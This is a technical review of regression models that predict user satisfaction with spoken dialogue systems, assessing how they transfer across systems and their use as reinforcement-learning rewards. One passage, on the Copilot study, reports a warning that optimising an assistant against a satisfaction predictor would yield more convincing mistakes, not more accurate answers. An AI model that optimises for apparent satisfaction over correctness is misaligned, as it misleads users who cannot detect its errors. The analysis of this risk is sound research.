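This is a lot to conclude from 32 dialogues. With all 21 predictors, R² was 0.728, but 21 columns of random numbers would average 21/31, or 0.68. The usual correction for the number of predictors reduces 0.728 to

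1 − (1 − 0.728) × 31/10 = 0.16

R² had fallen to 0.423 when four predictors remained, and the p-value of the last one removed implies an R² of about 0.37 for the final three. The best three of 21 unrelated measures would, on average, explain about a third of the variance in 32 scores, so 0.37 would be respectable only if the three had been chosen in advance. The reported p-values of 0.002, 0.006 and 0.015 are not corrected for this selection. If we multiply them by 21 as a rough correction, only the one for words per reply stays below 0.05, and only just.

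The other two predictors also have problems. Copilot supplied information in 370 of the 406 turns, so the number of such turns has a correlation of 0.981 with the total number of turns. The negative weight may only mean that people were less satisfied after long dialogues, perhaps because they kept asking when the answers didn't help. If so, cutting information out of the replies could lower satisfaction further. There were only 36 proactive turns, and 12 of them came from a single dialogue. If that dialogue was among the 32, its value was about five standard deviations above the mean, and one person's opinion could have strongly affected the weight.

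Elapsed time was even more skewed. The average was just under an hour, but one session lasted more than 15 hours, presumably because the participant left it open. Elapsed time dropped out of the regression, but with such an extreme value in the data, we can't tell from this whether users minded waiting.

Copilot users tended to be less satisfied when replies were longer, whereas the corresponding weight in the Communicator equation of 2001 was positive, possibly because long turns contained the itineraries that callers wanted. Copilot's replies averaged 129 words, and in one dialogue the average was 548. Someone who applied the Communicator equation to Copilot would have wrongly predicted higher satisfaction for the dialogues with the longest replies. In the automated version of the weather service, a larger share of moves that gave data went with a better opinion of the dialogue manager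 (a weight of 0.35), whereas a larger number of such moves went with lower satisfaction with Copilot. A share and a count are different measures, however, and when Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues tried the share, it was one of the first measures they removed.

Even the labels behind such counts may not carry over easily from one research group to another. The annotators' average agreement on their first batch of dialogue labels was only κ = 0.323, and it rose to 0.836 when they redid the batch. Another group that applied the same weights without giving its annotators the same practice could be counting different things.

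Task success was the last measure to drop out, with a p-value of 0.134. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that being right did not predict satisfaction, but the regression is weak evidence for this because, with so few dialogues, a partial correlation of 0.3 between task success and satisfaction would not have been significant. The measure is also hard to interpret. Its values run from 0.55 to 1.80, so it can't be an ordinary κ, which has a maximum of 1. The direct comparison between users' agreement and the experts' answers is much better evidence that satisfied users could be wrong.

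Task success had helped predict satisfaction on other systems. For TOOT, the train-timetable service, *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports that recognition, task success and elapsed time together explained 55% of the variance in satisfaction in its training data. One likely reason for the difference is that TOOT's users could often tell when they had the wrong train, while Copilot's users would have had to inspect the code and know the regulation to notice a mistake. Users' satisfaction is unlikely to depend on success they can't recognise. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues therefore warn developers not to optimise an assistant against their performance function, because they expect this to produce more convincing mistakes instead of more accurate answers.

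## Attempts to build predictors that carry over

Because the weights, and sometimes the useful measures, change from one system to another, several groups have tried to build predictors that work despite these changes. They have adjusted the weights to the number of errors, combined models from several systems, fitted separate regressions to different kinds of dialogue, and predicted ratings of single turns instead of whole conversations. The last two approaches gave encouraging results on unfamiliar systems or tasks, but the ratings they predicted came from people who had read or listened to the dialogues, not from the users.

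### Weights that depend on understanding errors

Engelbrecht, Kühnel and Möller (2008), in *Weighting the Coefficients in PARADISE Models to Increase Their Generalizability*, compared dialogues with different numbers of understanding errors. They found that the correlations between interaction parameters and satisfaction changed with the number of errors, and so proposed adjusting the weights to a system's main problems. In their 2010 paper on BoRIS and other systems, Engelbrecht and colleagues attributed the change to a shift in users' attention. For example, a caller whom the system keeps misunderstanding may hardly notice that its prompts are long-winded.

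A regression can represent this with an extra term:

Satisfaction = a + b·errors + c·length + d·(errors × length)

The effect of one more unit of length is then c + d·errors. If c is −0.6 and d is 0.1, the effect is −0.1 in a dialogue with five errors and −0.5 in a dialogue with one. An ordinary PARADISE regression fitted to a system that averages five errors would give length a weight of about −0.1. Applied to a system that averages one error, the same regression would greatly underestimate how much longer dialogues lower satisfaction.

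Changing correlations are weaker evidence than changing weights that users' priorities differ, though. Suppose each error always lowers satisfaction by 1 point and each minute by 0.5, length has a standard deviation of one minute, and unrelated influences have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the number of errors has a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between length and satisfaction is −0.22. If it has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation is −0.41, because errors account for less of the variation in satisfaction. The number of errors usually varies less when errors are rare, so correlations could change in this way even if users always cared equally about length, and adjusting the weights would then make predictions worse.

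Evaluators also can't work out from an error count how to adjust the weights for a new kind of conversation. *An Analysis of User Behaviors for Objectively Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2024) compares attentive listening, job interviews and first meetings, and finds that different user behaviours go with high ratings in each.

### Combining models from three databases

In 2010, Engelbrecht and colleagues tried a mixture of experts, which combines the predictions of several models trained on different data. They hoped that at least one model would suit any new dialogue. Their three databases contained 45 calls by 15 people to three commercial public transport services, 200 dialogues with the restaurant guide BoRIS, and 196 with the smart home system INSPIRE. They trained one model on each database and a fourth on all three.

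To avoid having too few examples of each rating, the team reduced the ratings to three levels: worse than "fair", "fair" and better than "fair". They built two kinds of model, both of which gave a probability for each level. Naive Bayes uses totals for the whole dialogue, such as the number of turns, and treats each total as separate evidence about the rating. A Markov chain uses the order of events. It estimates how often one event follows another in dialogues at each rating level, then computes which level makes a new sequence most likely.

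An invented example shows how the voting rule combines the predictions:

| Training data | Worse than fair (1) | Fair (2) | Better than fair (3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport services | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| BoRIS | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| INSPIRE | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Two of the three models give the highest probability to level 3, so a simple version of the rule predicts 3. The version that Engelbrecht and colleagues preferred averages only those two models, which gives probabilities of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55 for levels 1, 2 and 3. Its prediction is the mean of that distribution, 0.15 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.40. Averaging all three models would have given 2.10.

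The team tested each model on one user at a time, after removing that user's dialogues from the training data. The results below cover the users of all three databases, and the two votes use the preferred rule:

| Model | Naive Bayes: correlation | Naive Bayes: average error | Markov chain: correlation | Markov chain: average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport services only | −0.24 | 1.11 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
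| BoRIS only | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| INSPIRE only | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| All data pooled | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Vote among the three single-database models | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Vote among all four models | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The best mixture reached a correlation of 0.47, but the Naive Bayes model trained only on INSPIRE did better. Engelbrecht and colleagues still recommend the mixture as more reliable, because training only on INSPIRE gave much worse results with a Markov chain. This reasoning holds only when the vote includes the pooled model, since without it the mixture's correlation also depended heavily on the type of model.

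The errors were large for a three-level scale. About 73% of the ratings were one level above or below "fair", so predicting "fair" every time would give an average error of about 0.73. The pooled Naive Bayes model was hardly better. Engelbrecht and colleagues thought that even the mixture's results were too low for practical use.

The team deliberately kept the target database's other users in the training data, so this was also not a test on an unseen system. That makes it difficult to accept their suggestion that adding a few more databases might solve the transfer problem. The pooled model was the only one trained on data from every database, so it may have beaten most of the others because its training data included the target database. To find out whether other systems' data help, the team could have predicted INSPIRE ratings with a model trained on INSPIRE data alone and then with one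 trained on all three databases.

### A separate regression for each kind of dialogue

*Predicting User Satisfaction in Spoken Dialog System Evaluation With Collaborative Filtering* (Yang, Levow and Meng, 2012) applies an idea from recommendation systems, which predict a person's opinion of an item from opinions of similar items. Here the items are dialogues. The method clusters rated dialogues by features such as number of turns, recognition score and number of interruptions, and fits a linear regression to each cluster. It predicts the rating of a new dialogue using the regression for the closest cluster. An extended version clusters the dialogues twice, by features of the system's behaviour and by features of the user's, and takes a weighted average of the two predictions.

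Their main data were 5,000 dialogues with Let's Go!, a phone service from Carnegie Mellon University that gives bus times in Pittsburgh. On held-out Let's Go! dialogues, R² was 0.27 for an ordinary PARADISE regression, 0.31 for the clustered version and 0.39 for the extended one.

One likely reason for the gain is that satisfaction rose with dialogue length at first and then fell. Let's Go! asks for the bus, origin, destination and time, and confirms each answer, so a dialogue with fewer than ten system turns, which callers tended to rate low, has often ended before the caller got any information. Separate regressions can describe this change in direction, which a single straight line can't. They may still predict poorly on another system, because a service that confirms several answers at once could satisfy its callers in eight turns.

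Yang and colleagues tested the regressions on 310 dialogues from the Spoken Dialog Challenge of 2010, in which real callers used four bus information systems. Only three of the systems were new, because the fourth was Let's Go! itself. The predicted average rating was close to the actual average for every system except one, and the largest difference was 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This was a harder test of predicted averages than the one on BoRIS and INSPIRE, where the users were new but the training data included the system versions they used. It does not show whether the regressions carry over to other tasks or cities, because all four systems gave bus information for the same city.

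The clustered regressions also had a lower mean squared error than the ordinary regression on all four systems. The lowest was 0.80, or a typical error of about 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues do not report R² for this test, and the error is hard to judge without knowing how much the ratings varied. If their standard deviation was 0.9, R² would be close to zero, but if it was 1.2, R² would be about 0.45.

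Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, rated 11,000 dialogues in 45 days for a few hundred dollars. They read automatically produced transcripts, so they didn't hear the synthetic voice or experience the delays, and they couldn't always tell when the system had misheard. They agreed moderately well about whether the caller had completed the task, but less well about whether the system behaved as expected and how good it was overall. Yang and colleagues averaged the answers to these last two questions to get the satisfaction score.

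For the test on the challenge systems, they also included the workers' answers about task completion as inputs to the regressions. To use this predictor on a new system, an evaluator would need people to read and judge every dialogue, and could ask those people about satisfaction at the same time.

### A new skill on Alexa

Amazon researchers predicted the quality of each response rather than of the whole dialogue. Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues used 30,500 turns from 26 Alexa domains, such as music, weather and calendars, in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019). Trained annotators listened to the recordings and rated each response from 1 (the system failed to understand the user's goal) to 5 (it completely satisfied the goal). The researchers kept one Alexa skill, an add-on application, out of the training data and tested on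 200 turns from it.

| Model | Correlation on familiar single-turn domains | Correlation on the new skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasso (a linear regression that shrinks its weights) | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, did best on familiar domains and matched the neural network on the new skill. Its squared correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.45, a much smaller drop than in most of the German experiments. The linear regression also carried over fairly well. With only 200 test turns, its 95% confidence interval overlaps gradient boosting's, so the good result can't be due mainly to a more complicated model.

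A single feature may explain much more of it. The team checked Alexa's responses for phrases such as "sorry I don't know", which show that Alexa could not do what the user wanted. On the new skill, this feature appears to have raised the correlation from 0.496 to 0.67. Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, later pointed out that checking for set phrases would fail on a system that apologises in other words.

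Annotators' ratings are also easier to predict than users' own. The annotators shared one rating scale and agreed closely (a correlation of 0.94), so the models didn't have to account for some raters being stricter than others. The annotators were also told to consider what the user did next, such as rephrasing a request, and the models' inputs included a measure of rephrasing.

In a separate check with eight users, the annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.76 with the users' own ratings of the responses. If the same relation held on the new skill and the models' errors were unrelated to the differences between annotators and users, the predictions would correlate at about 0.67 × 0.76 = 0.51 with users' ratings and explain about 26% of the variance. That would be respectable for an unfamiliar task, although it concerns single responses on the same platform, not a whole dialogue on another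 company's system.

A companion study, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), collected users' own ratings of 1,042 dialogues. The study included both novices and experienced users because earlier models had failed to carry over between such groups. But each group had only five people, too few to show how novices and experienced users differ in general.

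In the 2020 study, Bodigutla and colleagues replaced most of the hand-made features with sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team tested how many dialogues from a new domain, booking and recommending films, the model needed in its training data:

| Share of the 450 film dialogues available for training | Correlation with annotators' ratings | Squared correlation |
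| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.61 |

About 45 dialogues from the new domain were enough to close half the gap, so for a developer with a new product, rating a small sample may be a better use of time than searching for a model that needs no new ratings.

The 2020 data came from two dialogue systems, one with separate components and one built as a single neural network. Bodigutla and colleagues trained and tested on dialogues from the same system or from both combined. They do not report training on one system and testing on the other. The highest correlation between their predictions and users' own ratings of whole dialogues, 0.70, comes from a random split with both systems in the training data.

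### Text embeddings and language models since 2024

Georgila (2024), in *Comparing Pre-Trained Embeddings and Domain-Independent Features*, reused the 2001 Communicator calls, which the callers themselves had rated. She trained on the first half of each system's usable dialogues, 500 in total, and tested on the other 506. Every system therefore appears in both halves, and many callers probably do too.

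Georgila averaged the embeddings of all the sentences in a dialogue and predicted each survey answer separately. For willingness to use the system again, the typical error was 1.394 points with ordinary measures such as duration and word error rate, and 1.337 when embeddings were added. Always predicting 3 gave an error of 1.516, and always predicting the most common answer gave 2.321.

These two baselines allow an estimate of R². The mean squared error from always predicting a number c is the variance of the ratings plus (mean − c)². If the most common answer was 1, the baseline errors imply a mean of 2.77 and a variance of 2.25. The variance is the same if it was 5, and any other answer would imply that the model did worse than predicting the mean. R² was therefore about 0.13 with the ordinary measures and 0.20 when embeddings were added.

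Embeddings could make transfer to a new system harder because, like the dialogue-act measures, they partly reveal which Communicator system the caller was using.

A general-purpose language model can rate dialogues without training on satisfaction scores, so its ratings don't depend on data from one system. In *ChatChecker* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.68 for casual conversation, but only 0.22 to 0.27 for three sets of task-oriented dialogues.

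Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* that the missing information is partly about the user. In their data, 90 Chinese speakers rated 6,474 replies from AI assistants while planning meals, gifts, trips or learning. When predicting a person's ratings for one type of task, the team's model could use that person's ratings from the other three. The study therefore tested whether predictions carry over to a new type of task, but not to new users or systems.

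| Method | Correlation with users' ratings |
| --- | --- |
| BERT, a language model trained to predict ratings | 0.01 |
| Best general-purpose language model judge | 0.21 |
| The user's own rating of the most similar earlier reply | 0.33 |
| Language model with a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences | 0.36 |

Copying an old rating from the same person worked almost as well as the best method, so part of the 0.36 probably comes from knowing who gives high ratings. These tests used a small language model, Qwen3-8B. On 20 of the users, the larger GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 with the same kind of information, compared with 0.34 for Qwen3-8B. An evaluator can use this method only for users who have already rated other conversations.

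## Two dialogue systems trained on a satisfaction regression

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns which ones lead to a high reward. A developer can use the satisfaction predicted by a regression as that reward. Walker did this with ELVIS, the email system. Rieser and Lemon (2008), in *Automatic Learning and Evaluation of User-Centered Objective Functions for Dialogue System Optimisation*, examined a reward they had used to train a music player for cars. In both cases users rated the trained system higher than a comparison version. These ratings are weaker evidence for the regressions than they seem, because neither study reports whether the original regression, with its weights unchanged, predicted the new ratings.

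### How ELVIS learned from predicted satisfaction

Walker needed a single number for how well each dialogue had gone. She expected a reward based on task completion to show no difference between ELVIS's strategies, because users could finish their tasks with any of them. She also thought that satisfaction alone was not enough, since a system has to help people complete a task. The performance function seemed to combine the two, although it weights completion only by how strongly it predicted user satisfaction.

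The training data were the 73 users' 219 dialogues with the version of ELVIS that chose its strategies at random. The regression fitted to them was

Performance = 0.27·N(completion) + 0.54·N(recognition) − 0.09·N(interruptions) + 0.15·N(rejections)

Completion is the user's yes-or-no answer, recognition is the average recognition score, and the other two are rates per utterance. R² was 0.39. The reported F statistic has 192 degrees of freedom, so the regression used only 197 of the dialogues, presumably because the others had missing values.

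The positive weight on rejections is odd, because few people enjoy hearing that the system has not understood them. One possible reason is that the recognition score already takes rejections into account. Among dialogues with the same score, those with more rejections may have had fewer outright misunderstandings. A system trained on this reward could still increase its reward by rejecting more utterances, but ELVIS could not, because its rejection rule was fixed.

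Walker then applied the equation to each training dialogue and used the predicted score as the reward at the end. Every earlier step had a reward of zero, so she had to work out which choices had led to high scores. She described each point in a dialogue by four facts: whether ELVIS knew the user's name, who had the initiative, how far the user had got with the tasks, and whether the user wanted to read or summarise messages. This gave 18 states, compared with 110,592 possible combinations in the full system. Having fewer states gave her more dialogues per state and therefore better estimates. There were still 2 × 3¹², or just over a million, possible policies.

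Q-learning gives a value, called a Q-value, to each choice in each state. The value is the total reward the system can expect if it makes that choice now and the best available choices afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a is the choice, R is any immediate reward, and P is the probability that a leads to state s′. The maximum is over the choices a′ available in s′, and the sum is over all possible next states.

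Suppose that after ELVIS takes the initiative, 60% of users ask it to read messages and 40% ask for a summary. When it reads out the first matching message, the predicted score averages 0.3. When it only lists the messages, the average is −0.2. Reading therefore has a value of 0.3, the average for the better choice. If the best way of summarising has a value of 0.1, the value of system initiative is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. If mixed initiative has a value of 0.05, the learned policy will start with system initiative. The poor dialogues in which ELVIS only listed the messages do not lower the value of system initiative, because the trained system would avoid that choice.

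Walker estimated the probabilities from the logs and repeated the calculation until the values changed by less than 5% of the range of predicted scores. This procedure is usually called value iteration. Standard Q-learning updates the values after each experience without estimating the probabilities, but both methods approximate the same Q-values.

Under the learned policy, ELVIS took the initiative and, when several messages matched a request, summarised them and read out the first. Its summaries gave both sender and subject at the start of a dialogue, and later only whichever was more useful in context. For the test, Walker had ELVIS give the shorter summaries throughout, because the switch depended on how far the user had got with the experimental tasks, which ELVIS could not know in ordinary use. She acknowledged that the changed policy might not be the best one, but the values for the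 two kinds of summary had been close at the start of the dialogue.

### The test on six new users

Six people who had never used ELVIS did the same tasks with the learned policy, producing 18 dialogues. They also filled in the same survey, so the test measured their reported satisfaction as well as the predicted score.

| Average per dialogue | Training, system initiative | Training, all | Test |
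| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction (survey points) | 28.9 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Users who said they had completed the task | 87% | 85% | 94% |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Interruptions per utterance | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Rejections per utterance | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Elapsed time (seconds) | 339 | 312 | 369 |

The 0.18 for interruptions must be a mistake, since the rate was 0.08 with system initiative and 0.09 with mixed initiative.

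Satisfaction rose by 4.2 points (p = 0.047). About a third of this gain is the difference between system initiative and the random mixture, which a comparison of survey scores would have shown without regression or learning.

The performance function does not explain the rest. A yes-or-no measure with 85% yes answers has a standard deviation of 0.36, so the rise in completion adds 0.27 × 0.09/0.36, or about 0.07 standard deviations, to predicted satisfaction. Recognition and rejections hardly changed, and the additional interruptions lower the prediction. The F value for the difference in satisfaction, 4.07, implies that satisfaction actually rose by about 0.5 standard deviations, roughly seven times as much. Recognition was clearly worse in the test than in the training dialogues that used system initiative. The function would probably have predicted lower satisfaction in the test than in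 those dialogues, but the scores were 2.8 points higher.

Users may have liked the trained system for reasons that the four measures don't capture, such as hearing a message straight away, or the six people may just have scored generously. The significance test does not rule out generous scoring, because it seems to treat the 18 dialogues as independent. If two scores from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, F falls to 4.07/(1 + 2 × 0.3) = 2.5, and p rises to about 0.11. The study also had no group of new users calling the random version at the same time.

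Because all the training users had filled in the survey, Walker could have used their actual scores as the rewards. Predicted scores have the advantage of leaving out much of the variation between strict and generous raters, but they also leave out any effect of a strategy that doesn't show up in the four measures. For example, if users preferred one way of summarising, but it changed neither recognition nor completion, their preference would affect the survey scores but not the reward.

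A performance function is more useful as a reward when there are no surveys, and Walker hoped that one would eventually allow ELVIS to learn during use. This function was not ready for that because it relied on users to say whether they had completed the task, and someone had to compare the recordings with the logs to measure speech recognition.

### A reward from Wizard-of-Oz dialogues

Walker's method requires a working system that can try several strategies. Rieser and Lemon's *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* (2011) describes how they trained their music player before any such system existed. They began with a Wizard-of-Oz experiment in German, in which six people took turns playing the system for 21 users. Each user did four tasks while steering a driving simulator. The hidden person playing the system could answer in speech or show search results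 on a screen. A program deleted words from 40% of the users' utterances to imitate recognition errors.

The main difficulty was deciding when to stop asking questions and present results. Long lists distract a driver, but shortening them takes more questions, and users disliked long dialogues. The hidden people sometimes handled this badly, and one responded to a search for Björk by putting 43 items on the screen.

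For the reward, Rieser and Lemon predicted "task ease", the average of two answers about how easy the task was and whether the user had trouble finding the information. The regression was

Task ease = −20.2·length + 11.8·completion + 8.7·screen score

where length is the number of turns and the screen score is the average of four answers about how the system combined speech and screen. R² was only 0.144, or 0.123 after adjusting for the number of predictors.

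A simulated user can't fill in a questionnaire, so Rieser and Lemon fitted curves that predict the screen score from the number of songs presented. The predicted score peaks at about 15 songs for lists on the screen and turns negative at four for spoken lists.

The system then trained in about 20,000 dialogues with a program that imitated the users in the experiment. It learned with a variant of SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but updates each value using the system's actual next choice instead of the best one. The resulting policy kept asking questions until the list was short enough, then presented it.

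The curves gave absurd values for lists much longer than those with good ratings. In one simulated dialogue, a comparison policy displayed well over 100 songs, and the curve scored the list at about −2,151, although users had answered on a five-point scale. The total reward for this dialogue was about −18,700. These values probably did little harm in training, because the policy should learn to avoid huge lists. But they make it uninformative to claim that the learned policy earned almost 18 times more reward with real users, where it averaged 38 and the comparison policy averaged −628.

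### What real users thought of the music player

Seventeen people tried the finished system, each doing six tasks with the learned policy and six with a policy that imitated the hidden people. They typed their requests in English, which kept speech recognition errors out of the results.

| Average | Imitation policy | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task ease (out of 7) | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Would use in future (out of 7) | 3.86 | 4.68 |
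| Turns | 5.86 | 5.07 |
| Items shown on the screen | 52.2 | 8.7 |

The differences in both ratings were highly significant. Since everyone used both policies, generous raters can't explain the result, as they could with ELVIS.

However, the imitation policy was easy to beat. Rieser and Lemon found no pattern in when the hidden people presented results, so the policy presented them at random, 48% of the time. It used the screen whenever there were at least four songs, however long the list. Almost any reward that penalised both long dialogues and enormous lists would have produced a better policy. The higher ratings are good evidence that the reward favoured roughly the right behaviour, but little evidence that its weights were the right size.

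Rieser and Lemon (2008), in *Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data*, also report that task ease was 49% higher with the learned policy than in the original experiment. The later experiment also switched from speech to typing, from German to English, and from a five-point to a seven-point scale, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the policy. The imitation policy also scored higher than the people it imitated, though Rieser and Lemon did not find this difference significant.

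### Refitting the reward

To examine the reward itself, Rieser and Lemon fitted the regression again to the ratings from each policy. The original weights appear here divided by 100, as they give them for this comparison:

| Ratings used | Length | Screen score | Completion | Adjusted R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wizard-of-Oz experiment | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Imitation policy | −0.34 | 0.54 | – | 0.55 |
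| Learned policy | −0.36 | 0.49 | – | 0.48 |

Task completion dropped out of the regression because nearly everyone in the user tests completed the tasks. Rieser and Lemon call the reward "relatively stable" across the three data sets. The coefficients kept the same signs, and the two later equations overlap almost perfectly (0.98 on their measure), but those two come from the same 17 people using the same system. The overlap with the Wizard-of-Oz equation was only 0.22.

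In reinforcement learning, the ratios between the weights matter more than their sizes, since doubling every weight doubles all the rewards and leaves the best policy unchanged. The weight on the screen score was 0.45 times the weight on length in the original equation, and 1.4 to 1.6 times that weight in the later ones. A system trained on either of the later equations would be more likely to ask another question to present a better list.

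The weights in the published equation are probably standardised. A least-squares equation in ordinary units must give the average rating when all its measures are at their averages. For the imitation policy, the published equation gives 3.50 + 0.54 × 4.57 − 0.34 × 5.86 = 3.98, but the average rating was 4.78. In training, however, the system lost 20.2 points for every turn, not for every standard deviation of length, so the balance between length and the other measures depended partly on the units.

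The studies may have counted turns differently. The hidden people took 793 turns in 84 dialogues, or about nine per dialogue, but Rieser and Lemon say that most of these dialogues were over 14 turns long, which must include the users' turns. In the user tests, a turn seems to be one exchange between system and user.

### Prediction errors

Rieser and Lemon also tested predictions. The last column below is 1 − (error/spread)², where spread is the standard deviation of the ratings. The first three rows use tenfold cross-validation.

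| Regression fitted to | Tested on | Typical error (points) | Spread of ratings | Implied R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wizard-of-Oz experiment | Same | 0.82 | 0.70 | −0.37 |
| Imitation policy | Same | 1.27 | 1.84 | 0.52 |
| Learned policy | Same | 1.06 | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Learned policy | Imitation policy | 1.23 | 1.84 | 0.55 |
| Imitation policy | Learned policy | 1.03 | 1.44 | 0.49 |

Rieser and Lemon conclude that the Wizard-of-Oz reward is "a valid first estimate of real users' preferences" and makes accurate predictions despite its low fit. The table does not support this, because the Wizard-of-Oz regression appears only in the first row, where the test dialogues come from the same experiment. They never applied its weights to the ratings of people who used the real system.

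Even in the first row, the predictions were not usefully accurate. Rieser and Lemon divide each error by the top of the rating scale, which gives 16% for the Wizard-of-Oz regression and 15–18% for the others. But errors can be small simply because the ratings hardly vary. The spread of 0.70 comes from their paper on learning from Wizard-of-Oz data. If it describes the same ratings, predicting the average every time would have been more accurate than using the regression, but it might describe averages per person, which vary less. In either case, the regression's R² of 0.144 on the training data means it reduced the typical error there by only 7%.

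The last two rows are real tests of transfer. A regression fitted to one policy predicted ratings of the other about as well as it predicted new ratings of the policy it was fitted to. Unlike a squared correlation, these figures also count predictions that are consistently too high or too low. This is the best evidence in either study that a satisfaction regression can still predict ratings after the policy changes.

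The test is limited because the same people rated both policies and because one of the two predictors was their own opinion of the screen and speech output. People who give high marks on one part of a questionnaire often give them on another. If the weights are standardised, length alone would explain only about 30% of the variance for the imitation policy and 26% for the learned one. The rest depends on questionnaire answers, which a system doesn't have during training. The test did not include the curves that replaced those answers.

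The Wizard-of-Oz equation might have done reasonably well on the new ratings. If its weights are also standardised, and length and screen score are correlated as the published R² values imply, its predictions would have a squared correlation of about 0.47 with ratings of the imitation policy and 0.41 with ratings of the learned one. Length and screen score each affect predicted satisfaction in the same direction in all three equations, so even quite different weights rank the dialogues similarly. However, this estimate reuses the questionnaire answers and ignores whether the predictions are too high or too low overall.

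### What changed in each experiment

| | ELVIS | Music player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data for the reward | 219 dialogues with random strategies | 84 Wizard-of-Oz dialogues |
| Change of system | None apart from the policy | From a hidden person to a program, speech to typing, German to English |
| People in the final test | 6 | 17 |
| Comparison | Earlier users of the random version | The same people using another policy |
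| Surveyed ratings improved | Yes | Yes |
| Original reward tested on the new ratings | Not reported | No, only refitted |

ELVIS is the simpler case because the system and tasks stayed the same, and the random version could already have followed the learned policy. The regression had therefore probably been trained on similar dialogues. Even so, satisfaction rose far more than the function would have predicted. The music player is a much harder case because almost everything changed, and the large shift in the weights suggests that the reward did not fully carry over. The player's success with users shows that an inaccurate reward can still be good enough to remove an obvious fault, such as showing a driver 50 songs.

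Neither experiment followed people for long. Walker points out that all her users were novices and that their preferences might change as they got used to ELVIS, which would also change the performance function. The regression trained on novices failed on ANNIE's experts, so this is a serious possibility for an email system that people might call every day.

Both studies had collected the data for a more direct test. Walker had survey scores and all four measures for her 18 test dialogues, though so small a sample would have given only a rough answer. Rieser and Lemon had 204 rated dialogues, enough to show whether the reward they had trained on, including its curves, distinguished easy tasks from frustrating ones.

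## Why some models carried over and others did not

Nobody had found a common model for different systems and users, according to Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues (2009), in *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems*. But the attempts failed to very different degrees, and some succeeded:

| Training data → new data | What changed | Evidence | R² before | R² after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
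| ELVIS → other ELVIS dialogues | Nothing | Held-out dialogues | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Music player, imitation policy → learned policy | Policy | Transfer test | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| INSPIRE → left-out users | Users | Transfer test | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| BoRIS → left-out users | Users | Transfer test | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Novices → ANNIE experts | Users, perhaps task | Transfer test | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Physics tutor, recorded → synthetic voice | Users, voice | Transfer test | 0.27 | 0.00 |
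| INSPIRE experiment 1 → experiment 2 | Users, site, some prompts | Transfer test | – | −0.32 |
| Weather service, human → automated manager | Users, dialogue manager | Refit | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Communicator 2000 → 2001 | Users, trips, systems, some measures | Refit | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| ELVIS → TOOT | Users, system, task | Transfer test | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| ELVIS → ANNIE | Users, system, task | Transfer test | 0.42 | 0.36 |
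| Alexa, familiar domains → new skill | Task | Transfer test | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Most of the "before" figures are R² on the training data. The music player's figure comes from cross-validation, and Alexa's figures are squared correlations between the linear regression's predictions and annotators' ratings. For the refits, the second figure is the fit of a new regression.

A larger change in system, task or users did not always mean a larger loss of predictive power. The ELVIS regression did well on a different system with a different task, while the INSPIRE regression lost two thirds of its explained variance on new users of the same system. At least five other factors affect these results.

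### How much the measures vary

Suppose that satisfaction depends on one measure x, such as recognition accuracy, and on other influences that are unrelated to it. Each unit of x raises satisfaction by b points. If x has a standard deviation of σx and the other influences have a standard deviation of σe, then

R² = b²σx² / (b²σx² + σe²)

The numerator is the variance in satisfaction due to x, and the denominator is the total variance.

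Suppose a model predicts user satisfaction from speech recognition accuracy alone. Let b be the change in satisfaction per unit of accuracy, σx the standard deviation of accuracy across dialogues, and σe the standard deviation of the part of satisfaction that accuracy doesn't explain. If all three equal 1, R² is 0.50 and the standardised weight of accuracy is 0.71. On a second system, where accuracy varies less from one dialogue to the next, σx might be only 0.5. R² then falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.20 and the standardised weight falls to 0.45, although b is unchanged and users respond to recognition exactly as before.

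Normalising can make the loss of fit worse. If an evaluator computes z-scores from the second system's data but keeps the old standardised weight of 0.71, the predicted differences between calls are too large and R² falls to 0.13. A different standardised weight on a new system therefore does not by itself show that its users have different priorities.

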